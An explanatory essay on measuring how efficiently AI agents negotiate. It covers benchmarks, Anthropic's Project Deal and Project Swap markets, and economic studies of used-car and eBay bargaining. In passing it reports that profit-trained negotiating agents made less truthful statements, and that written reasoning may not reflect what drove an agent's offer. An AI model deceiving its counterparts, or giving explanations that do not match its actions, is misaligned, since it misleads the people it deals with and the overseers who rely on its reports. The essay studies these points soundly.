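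To find out whether the agents had understood the list, the researchers used the reasoning that the agents write before each reply. A second language model extracted beliefs about the partner from this text, each consisting of a term and a direction, such as "price, lower". A belief counted as correct if the term was among the five that mattered most to the partner and the direction was right. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers scored above 0.7. Uninformed agents scored lower but better than chance.

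Two further measures track how each agent used its beliefs. The first adds up how far a new offer moves toward what the agent thinks its partner wants. The second averages how far the same offer moves in the agent's favour on the issues that matter most to it. Each term runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a seller believes that the buyer wants a lower price, and concedes 0.2 on price. If the seller's top three terms are price, delivery date and the trade-in allowance, and nothing else changes, its gain is −0.2/3, or −0.07. If it also moves the trade-in allowance 0.3 in its own favour, its gain is (−0.2 + 0.3)/3, or +0.03, so it gets something in return for the concession.

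When the agents made concessions, they typically gained almost nothing or ended up worse off. Sellers, for example, often gave up their preferred model or interior without getting a higher price in return. The final price was much more closely related to the first price mentioned than to how much either side cared about price.

These measures probably make the agents look worse than they were. A seller may concede now and get something back in the buyer's next offer, but the second measure counts only changes in the seller's own offer. It also gives each top term equal weight. If price accounts for half of the seller's utility and the trade-in for a tenth, the offer with a "gain" of +0.03 lowers the seller's utility by 0.07.

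When both sides had the list, their deals were still about a third closer to the Pareto frontier on average, for both Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's mean distance fell from 0.109 to 0.074. A seller that accommodates the buyer without getting anything in return serves its owner badly, but it can still move the pair toward the frontier. However, the study compares agents that had the list with agents that didn't, so it doesn't establish that more accurate beliefs within either group led to better deals.

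The rise in failed talks in that experiment, from 5% to 13%, may be due to chance. The researchers included the same two conditions in their other experiment with the same model, where 13% of talks failed without the list and 14% with it.

Finally, each agent had to state what it would concede and what it wanted in return before every offer. This didn't help. The distance for informed pairs was 0.058 instead of 0.053, and failed talks rose from 13% to 20%. In one exchange, the buyer offered a larger down payment for a higher trade-in allowance, and the seller then offered free accessories to get the allowance back down. Each proposal made sense on its own, but the agents made no progress.

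### What written reasoning can prove

The evidence about beliefs is weaker than the evidence about deals. Informed agents had the answers in their prompts, so a high score may show only that they copied those answers into their reasoning. The researchers don't report checking the second model's readings against human ones. In one published example, an uninformed buyer wrote about what "the buyer" wanted, meaning itself, which the second model could mistake for a belief about the partner. Any such error would also distort the measure of concessions, which relies on the same extracted beliefs.

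Even a correct reading of an agent's explanation may not reveal what caused its offer. *Who Should Know What?* found 13 cases in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would lose it money. In 11 of them, the model recommended refusing in its written explanation. One buyer with a limit of $41.40 accepted $55, then calculated the $13.60 loss in its explanation and concluded that it should reject the offer. The required reply format put the decision before the explanation, so the model may have noticed the mistake too late.

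The prompts may also have contributed to the free concessions. Cosentino and colleagues told agents that "Making a deal is important!" and, late in the talks, to accept anything better than walking away. But they also told agents not to give things away for nothing, so the prompts don't fully explain the behaviour.

### A partner that follows a script

When two language models negotiate badly, it is hard to tell which one is at fault. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues replaced one of them with a program. The program has a hidden type, which consists of a reservation price, an urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). It never accepts a price beyond its reservation price. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability that depends on the offer, its type, the time left and how the tested agent has been conceding.

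If the partner program doesn't accept or walk away, it moves part of the way from its last price toward its limit. For example, a seller with a limit of $60 that last asked for $100 and concedes a quarter of the difference would next ask for $90, plus or minus some random noise. A language model puts the program's decision into words but can't change it. Every tested model faces the same 1,800 cases with the same hidden types, so differences in results come from the tested model and not from a more or less generous partner.

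The researchers then gave some agents extra help in two steps, first the best possible estimate of the program's type based on the talks so far, and then the true type. They compared the results with a reference policy computed to maximise the agent's average profit. The table shows how much of the gap between the unaided agent and this policy each step accounts for. Each row adds up to 100%, so the uncertainty figure for GPT-4o-mini and the last figures for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 follow from the others.

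| Model | Better estimate | Knowing the true type | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, bargained badly even when it knew everything about its partner. Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from the better estimate, but it did better than the reference policy when given the true type.

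Zhang and colleagues call the middle column the effect of uncertainty, but an agent could in principle have done much better with the estimate it had. The reference policy doesn't know the true type either and works from the same kind of estimate. A large part of the problem is therefore deciding well under uncertainty, although the reference policy also has the advantage of knowing the rules by which the program responds.

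The benchmark also asks agents directly to estimate the type, which avoids having a second model interpret their reasoning. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate estimates of the 13 models but ranked only ninth in the share of the gains it took. The leading models' estimates didn't improve over ten rounds. All 13 models earned less when the program's messages gave real clues to its stance than when the messages were neutral. The researchers think friendly messages led agents to concede too much.

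These results explain why an agent does badly for its owner, but not why two agents waste value together. TERMS-Bench covers only price, and the leading models closed at least 95% of worthwhile deals, so there is little waste to explain.

### Which explanation fits which loss

Ignorance is the better-supported explanation for poor terms when there are many ways to trade. Providing exact values improved every model's offers in the ten-good markets, and even a ranked list brought car deals about a third closer to the frontier. Those deals still fell short of it, but a ranked list leaves out how much each term matters, so ignorance could also explain part of the remaining gap.

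How agents use their knowledge is a better explanation for the auction losses and the lopsided prices. It also explains why totals fell in the two-good barter, though it may not explain any loss of Pareto efficiency there.

Whether an owner would want an agent to share information may depend on what it reveals. In auction tests with four models, sellers got a smaller share of the gains when only buyers had exact values and costs, and a larger share when only sellers had them. An owner therefore has a reason to keep a reservation price secret. But in the car negotiations, buyers did better when the seller knew their priorities. Revealing priorities while hiding the reservation price could improve both the owner's outcome and the joint outcome, although a seller that bargained harder than those 2025 models might charge more for each term the buyer revealed as a priority.

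## Agents trading for real people, whose preferences must be inferred

In the experiments so far, researchers could calculate the Pareto frontier because they had assigned both sides' utilities. When an agent trades for a real person, nobody has those numbers. The agent works from what its owner told it, and an outside observer usually sees only offers, prices and outcomes.

When preferences must be inferred, it is hard to tell whether even a simple outcome was efficient. If a buyer and a seller fail to reach a deal, they may have missed one that would have benefited both, or they may have correctly found that the seller valued the item more. Asking them afterwards doesn't settle it, because people who expect to bargain again have a reason to misstate their limits. Agents can also reach a deal that is efficient under the utilities they used but inefficient for the people they represent.

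### A perfect deal with the wrong values

In the example with three books, two hats and a ball, each hat is worth 3 points to A and 1 to B, and every other item is worth 1 to A and 2 to B. Suppose A sends an agent. In a short chat beforehand, A talks about ball games and a little about reading but never mentions hats. The agent infers that A values each book at 2, each hat at 0 and the ball at 4, which still totals 10 points for the pile. B's agent has the correct values for B.

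The two agents then bargain flawlessly. A gets the ball and one book, and B gets two books and both hats. By the agents' figures, each side gets 6 points, and no division has a larger total or Nash product.

| Measure | With the agents' values | With the owners' true values |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities (A,B) | (6,6) | (2,6) |
| Pareto-efficient? | Yes | No |
| Distance to frontier | 0 | 3.16 |
| Joint surplus share | 12/12 = 100% | 8/14 = 57% |
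| Nash product | 36/36 = 100% | 12/48 = 25% |

The true total of 8 is lower than the average of 10 for a random division. B also loses two points because of the misunderstanding between A and A's agent, since giving A the hats and B everything else would have produced (6,8).

An evaluator who trusted the agent's values would also misjudge the better deal. Under those values, the (6,8) division is worth nothing to A and is inefficient, since A could have had the ball instead of the hats without any loss to B.

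Benchmarks with assigned utilities measure only the first column, so an agent could score perfectly on all of them and still do badly for a person whose preferences it has misunderstood.

### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded real goods for real people. Anthropic, which develops Claude, recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than 10 minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. For a week, the agents posted listings and haggled in the company's chat system without consulting the employees, who then met and exchanged the goods.

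The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. They had listed more than 500 items, so over 60% went unsold. Some of the unsold items probably should have stayed with their owners because nobody else wanted them enough, but others may have had a willing buyer whose agent never found them. The number of deals doesn't show how many items were in each group.

Since the agents could pay each other, an efficient market would have given each item to the person who valued it most, as far as budgets allowed. To check this, Anthropic would have needed to know how much each of 69 people valued each of more than 500 items, which is over 34,000 valuations. Even those wouldn't be enough, because the value of one item can depend on what else a person has. For example, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which was probably a bad deal even though the agent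 had guessed his taste exactly.

The prices people gave in the interviews are only a partial substitute for their true preferences. They were also instructions to a negotiator, so people had a reason to overstate or understate them. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining named asking prices about $26 higher than other sellers did.

### What the stronger model changed

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, and only one determined who got what. Two copies used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Opus and a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

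For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable next to the median price of $12, but they are weak evidence about efficiency. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, and the higher price only moved $27 from the buyer to the seller.

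The number of deals is more relevant. In the mixed markets, participants completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. Opus agents may have found worthwhile trades that Haiku agents would have missed, or they may have reached the same trades first. The published totals don't support the first explanation. The analysis covers 782 transactions over the four markets, so the three markets without published totals averaged 199, compared with 186 in the all-Opus market that counted. But this comparison is weak because one of those three markets was also all-Opus.

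Participants rated the deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average rating was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. These ratings reflect how the parties divided the gain, so they don't show whether a larger gain was available either.

Participants also ranked the bundles of purchases and sales they would have had in each market. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. They may instead have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars on each.

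Rankings like these can show that one market's outcome is inefficient, if everyone liked their bundle in another market at least as much and someone liked it more. With 61 people giving rankings, such agreement is unlikely, and its absence wouldn't rule out a Pareto improvement among the many outcomes that none of the four markets produced.

Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for a service like this. That is decent evidence that many of them gained something compared with keeping their belongings, but it doesn't show how much more they could have gained.

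### Books in six offices

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) goes further by collecting a separate record of what people wanted. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about their reading. An agent then traded on an open trading floor to get them a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, so the researchers could compare each agent's ranking with its owner's.

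The agents' rankings matched their owners' on 61% of pairs of books. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent ordered about 27 correctly, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it still leaves a lot of room for mistaken trades.

To see how much, suppose two agents swap books because each believes its owner would prefer the other one. If each belief is right 61% of the time, independently of the other, the results are:

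- both owners gain: 0.61 × 0.61 = 37%
- one gains and the other loses: 2 × 0.61 × 0.39 = 48%
- both lose: 0.39 × 0.39 = 15%

So a swap that both agents predict is a Pareto improvement would actually be one only 37% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because agents can look for trades where their predictions are more confident, and an agent is more likely to rank two books correctly when its owner strongly prefers one of them. Misranking two books that the owner likes almost equally also leaves the owner only slightly worse off.

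Anthropic found that the agents traded well. The market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their owners. In the disclosure experiments, each agent knew its own side's values exactly but not its partner's, so the two problems need different remedies. In the hats example, A's agent could tell B's agent everything it believed about A and the two would still reach the same bad deal.

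The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Project Deal's results are consistent with this. Its aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from their higher asking prices, and its aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

Researchers can rerun a market dozens of times with agents, which is an advantage over studying people, who would remember the earlier runs. But rerunning the market can't recover a preference that the owner never mentioned. A longer chat with the owner might, but it would take up time that the agent was supposed to save.

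### Inferring private values from used-car sales

Economists faced a similar problem before AI agents existed, because human bargainers don't disclose their limits either. In VoxEU's *The losses from failed negotiations*, Bradley Larsen notes that nearly every empirical study of bargaining avoids the problem by assuming that bargaining is efficient. His *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (2020) instead estimates the losses, using data on about 265,000 attempts to sell used cars to dealers in the United States.

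Each attempt to sell starts with an auction in which the price rises until one bidder remains. If the final price is below a secret reserve price set by the seller, the auction house usually contacts the seller, who can accept the auction price, quit or make a counteroffer. The two sides may then go back and forth by phone. The records cover both sales and failed talks at six auction houses from January 2007 to March 2010. They include the reserve price, the auction price and every offer made by phone.

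These records don't show whether any particular failed negotiation was wasteful. In the sample of cars sold by dealers, 14,644 negotiations ended with the buyer's reply to the seller's first counteroffer, and 88% of those produced no sale. The buyers may have valued the cars less than the sellers did, or they may have been holding out for a better price. Larsen therefore estimates how values are distributed across all buyers and sellers, not each person's value.

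The auction makes buyers' values easier to infer. A bidder has no reason to drop out before the price reaches their value or to stay in once the price exceeds it. The price stops when the second-last bidder drops out, so it is roughly the second-highest value among the bidders. From these prices and information on the number of bidders, Larsen can estimate the distribution of all bidders' values. The calculation also accounts for differences between cars, including features that both parties could see but that aren't in the records.

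Sellers are harder, because they have a strategic reason to set the reserve price above their true value. Larsen uses their first response to the auction price instead. A seller who accepts a price must value the car at no more than that, and one who quits must value it at no less. A counteroffer could come from either kind of seller. This gives a range for each price *p*:

share who accept *p* ≤ share of sellers who value the car at *p* or less ≤ 1 − share who quit at *p*

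Suppose that at an auction price of $6,000, 60% of sellers accept, 25% quit and 15% make a counteroffer. The share who value the car at $6,000 or less must then lie between 60% and 75%. The uncertainty comes from counteroffers and from the few buyers who decline to bargain. These make up about 16% of cases in the dealer sample, so the range is fairly narrow on average.

Finally, Larsen estimates which buyer-seller pairs trade. For each combination of reserve price and auction price, Larsen uses the records to find the lowest buyer value at which a sale goes through, then calculates the loss by comparing these sales with those that would occur if a car sold whenever the buyer valued it more than the seller.

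| | Cars sold by dealers | Cars sold by large institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that failed despite a possible gain | 17.2–22.5% | 19.9–23.5% |
| Average shortfall from the second best | $377–1,123 | $223–834 |
| Share of first-best gains lost | 17–23% | 12–20% |

About 35% of negotiations failed, so between half and two thirds of the failures wasted a gain. The rest were correct.

Private information alone explains very little of this loss. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies that some loss is unavoidable, but Larsen estimates the gap between the first and second best at only $9 to $59. The rest could come from the bargaining rules or from traders settling into a poor equilibrium. The procedure that would achieve the second best may also be impractical, since its designer would need to know how traders' values are distributed.

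A seller can bring an unsold car back another week, and a buyer can bid on a similar one, so Larsen's "values" include what each party expects from trying again. The dollar figures therefore estimate only how much more the parties would gain if this one negotiation were efficient and their future prospects stayed the same.

### Why the method may fail for agents

Larsen's method relies on sellers never accepting less than the car is worth to them. That is reasonable for professional dealers, but language models sometimes do accept less, as GPT-4.1 did when it sold to o3 below its own cost.

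Suppose an agent sells a bicycle for $38 when the owner would not have accepted less than $50. An economist applying the method would conclude that the owner valued the bicycle at $38 or less, and might count the sale as a gain. Even if the agent never made such mistakes, the method would recover only the values the agent acted on, which were the wrong ones in the example of the hats.

Owners' own choices are better evidence of their preferences. Larsen and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*, infer a seller's value from the secret reserve price the seller picked. A higher reserve price makes a sale less likely but can bring a better price. Suppose raising the reserve price on a car slightly would cut the chance of a sale from 70% to 68% and the seller's expected revenue from $4,200 to $4,100. The seller would give up $100 of expected revenue to raise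 the chance of keeping the car by 2 percentage points, so a seller who is indifferent between the two reserve prices must value the car at $100/0.02 = $5,000.

An agent marketplace could apply the same idea if owners set the reserve prices and agents only haggled. The inference would still require owners to understand roughly how the reserve price affects their chances of a deal. Used-car professionals probably understand this, but first-time users may not.

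### What eBay's price records can show

*Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) had far more data but less information about values. It covered over 88 million listings on eBay's Best Offer platform, where a buyer can propose a lower price than the seller is asking. More than 25 million of the listings led to back-and-forth bargaining. In the published version, a third of these interactions ended in immediate agreement, as theory predicts when both sides are fully informed. Most ended in delay or disagreement, as theorists expect when values are private.

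Bergemann and colleagues' summary of the records also reports that more patient buyers got lower prices and experienced traders captured more of the surplus. Bargainers also tended to split the difference between the last two offers. This is harmless when only the price is open, but it can waste value in a contract with several terms, as it did in the bicycle sale with delivery and returns.

These records don't contain the size of the gains. A $40 sale could involve a buyer who would have paid $41 or one who would have paid $100. Larsen had separate evidence about buyers' values from an auction held beforehand, but these sales had no such auction.

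This also limits what we can learn from agents trained on such records. In *Optimal Bargaining on Ebay Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Green and Plunkett first trained neural networks to behave like the human buyers and sellers in a large public eBay dataset. They then trained a reinforcement learner to do as well as possible against these simulated people, as either buyer or seller. The later paper *The Science of the Deal* (2022) reports that the learned buyer starts lower than human buyers and bargains for longer. The learned seller treats an offer as a signal of how much the buyer would pay and how desirable the item is, a signal that human sellers ignore.

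Both agents are useful evidence that people could negotiate better deals for themselves, but they don't show whether such agents make trade more efficient. A low opening bid may only shift money from the seller to the buyer, and it may also prevent some sales that would have benefited both sides. A seller that interprets offers well might save some of those sales by conceding to buyers with low limits, or it might hold out for more from everyone. Measuring efficiency would require the sellers' and buyers' true values, and a network that imitates a seller's replies learns what sellers do without learning what the item is worth to them.

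The simulated people also don't adapt. If every buyer on eBay used the learned strategy, sellers would probably raise their asking prices or refuse low offers outright.

### Asking people for rankings

An organiser can avoid much of this inference by asking people to rank the options. Rankings are easier to give than dollar values, and they are enough to check Pareto efficiency when each person receives one item and nobody pays.

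They can also reveal trades that pairs of bargainers would miss. Suppose Ana has a thriller, Ben a cookbook and Cleo an atlas. Ana most wants the cookbook, Ben the atlas and Cleo the thriller, and each ranks their own book second. No two of them will swap, because one of the pair would get their last choice. But if Ana gives the thriller to Cleo, Cleo gives the atlas to Ben and Ben gives the cookbook to Ana, everyone gets their favourite.

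The standard way to find such exchanges is called top trading cycles. Everyone points to the owner of the book they like best, possibly themselves. When the pointing forms a closed loop, the people in it trade and leave, and the rest repeat the process with the remaining books. The result is Pareto-efficient if nobody is indifferent between two books. The first people to leave get their favourites, the next get the best of what is left, and so on, so nobody can do better without taking a book from someone who left earlier. Lying doesn't help, because a false ranking can't bring back a book that has left with an earlier group.

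According to *Minimally rational reallocation of objects* (Ekici and Yenmez, 2026), this is the only rule that removes the incentive to lie, leaves nobody worse off than with their own book, and leaves no pair who would both gain by swapping with each other. The paper also shows that if the number of people in one exchange is capped, no rule can combine honest reporting with even weak versions of the other conditions. A trading floor where agents can make only two-way swaps has such a cap.

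Top trading cycles would suit a book swap, but not a market with cash like Project Deal, because rankings don't show how much someone would pay. If the agents supplied the rankings after a five-minute chat, the outcome would be efficient for those rankings, which would disagree with the owners' own on about four pairs of books in ten. To avoid this, people would have to rank the books themselves, which is feasible for ten books but tedious for 500.

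### Estimating utilities from transcripts

For larger markets, a language model could estimate what each person wanted by reading that person's conversation with their own agent. This is a better source than the negotiation transcript, because people have much less reason to mislead their own agents than agents have to bluff each other. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training agents on profit made their statements in negotiation less truthful.

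But if A never mentioned hats, an evaluator reading the same chat is likely to make the same mistake as the agent and give the (2,6) deal a perfect score. Their agreement would look like confirmation, even though both relied on the same incomplete evidence.

An evaluator therefore needs information that the agent didn't have. Project Swap's rankings, for example, made it possible to measure how often the agents were wrong. In a larger market, the evaluator could ask each person to rank a small random sample of items and use the answers to estimate the error for the other items. The estimate would be reasonable for the market as a whole, even if any one person's utilities remained uncertain.

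### Offering a better deal afterwards

Researchers can also test whether an agreement is efficient without estimating anyone's utilities. After the parties settle, a neutral third party proposes a different deal, known as a post-settlement settlement, which replaces the first only if both accept it. If they do, each presumably prefers the new terms, so the original deal was inefficient.

In the hats example, the third party could propose replacing the (2,6) division with (6,8). Both owners should accept, since A gains four points and B gains two. The third party should ask the owners themselves, because A's agent would refuse. The agent estimates that the new deal would lower A's utility from 6 to 0.

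A refusal doesn't prove that the original deal was efficient, because there may be another improvement that nobody proposed, or one party may be holding out for an even better offer. The share of deals that people agree to replace is therefore a lower bound on the share that were inefficient. Parties who expect a second round may also hold back in the first, so a researcher would do better to test a small random sample of deals without announcing which.

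A similar offer can measure the loss from failed price negotiations. Suppose the buyer's and seller's limits both lie between $0 and $100. After the talks fail, a program draws a price at random from that range, and the sale goes ahead if both owners privately accept it. Neither owner gains by lying, because their answers don't affect the price. If the buyer's limit is $80 and the seller's is $60, both will accept any price from $60 to $80. That is one fifth of the range, and one fifth of $100 is the $20 they failed to gain. If no worthwhile trade existed, they will never both accept. Over many failed talks, the share in which both owners accept, multiplied by $100, therefore estimates the average gain lost per failure.

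The estimate would be noisy when the gains are small compared with the range, and it would need a large market. But it measures what the owners want without assuming that their agents bargained sensibly.

### How well people do for themselves

An agent that falls short of the Pareto frontier can still be worth using. It may only need to lose less value than its owner would, counting the time the owner would spend negotiating.

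Thompson and Hrebec (1996), cited by Bergemann and colleagues, showed that people in laboratory negotiations routinely waste value because they fail to see how their interests fit together. In the worst cases, both sides want the same thing and don't find out. For example, a buyer and a seller may both prefer delivery on Monday, but each assumes the other wants Friday and offers Wednesday as a compromise, though Monday would have been better for both. The experimenters assign the preferences in such studies, so they don't have to infer the waste from anyone's behaviour.

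Larsen's study of professionals haggling over a price provides a baseline. If every completed sale was worthwhile, its figures imply that they missed 21% to 27% of worthwhile trades. The five language models that Bergemann and colleagues compared missed 2% to 14% on average, but the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained missed 25% when it faced GPT-5.4.

The models' lower figures aren't proof that they bargain more efficiently than car dealers. Bargaining over a car begins only after an auction has failed to reach the seller's reserve price, so most of the easy sales have already been made. A dealer can also come back next week, whereas a simulated agent gets nothing if it walks away. The agents knew their exact limits, because researchers had written them into the prompts.

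A fairer comparison would have people and agents trade the same goods in the same market. None of the four markets in Project Deal had people trading for themselves, so even a full record of what the goods were worth to them wouldn't have shown whether the agents did better or worse than their owners would have. People trading for themselves know if they already own a snowboard, but they may give up long before looking through 500 listings.
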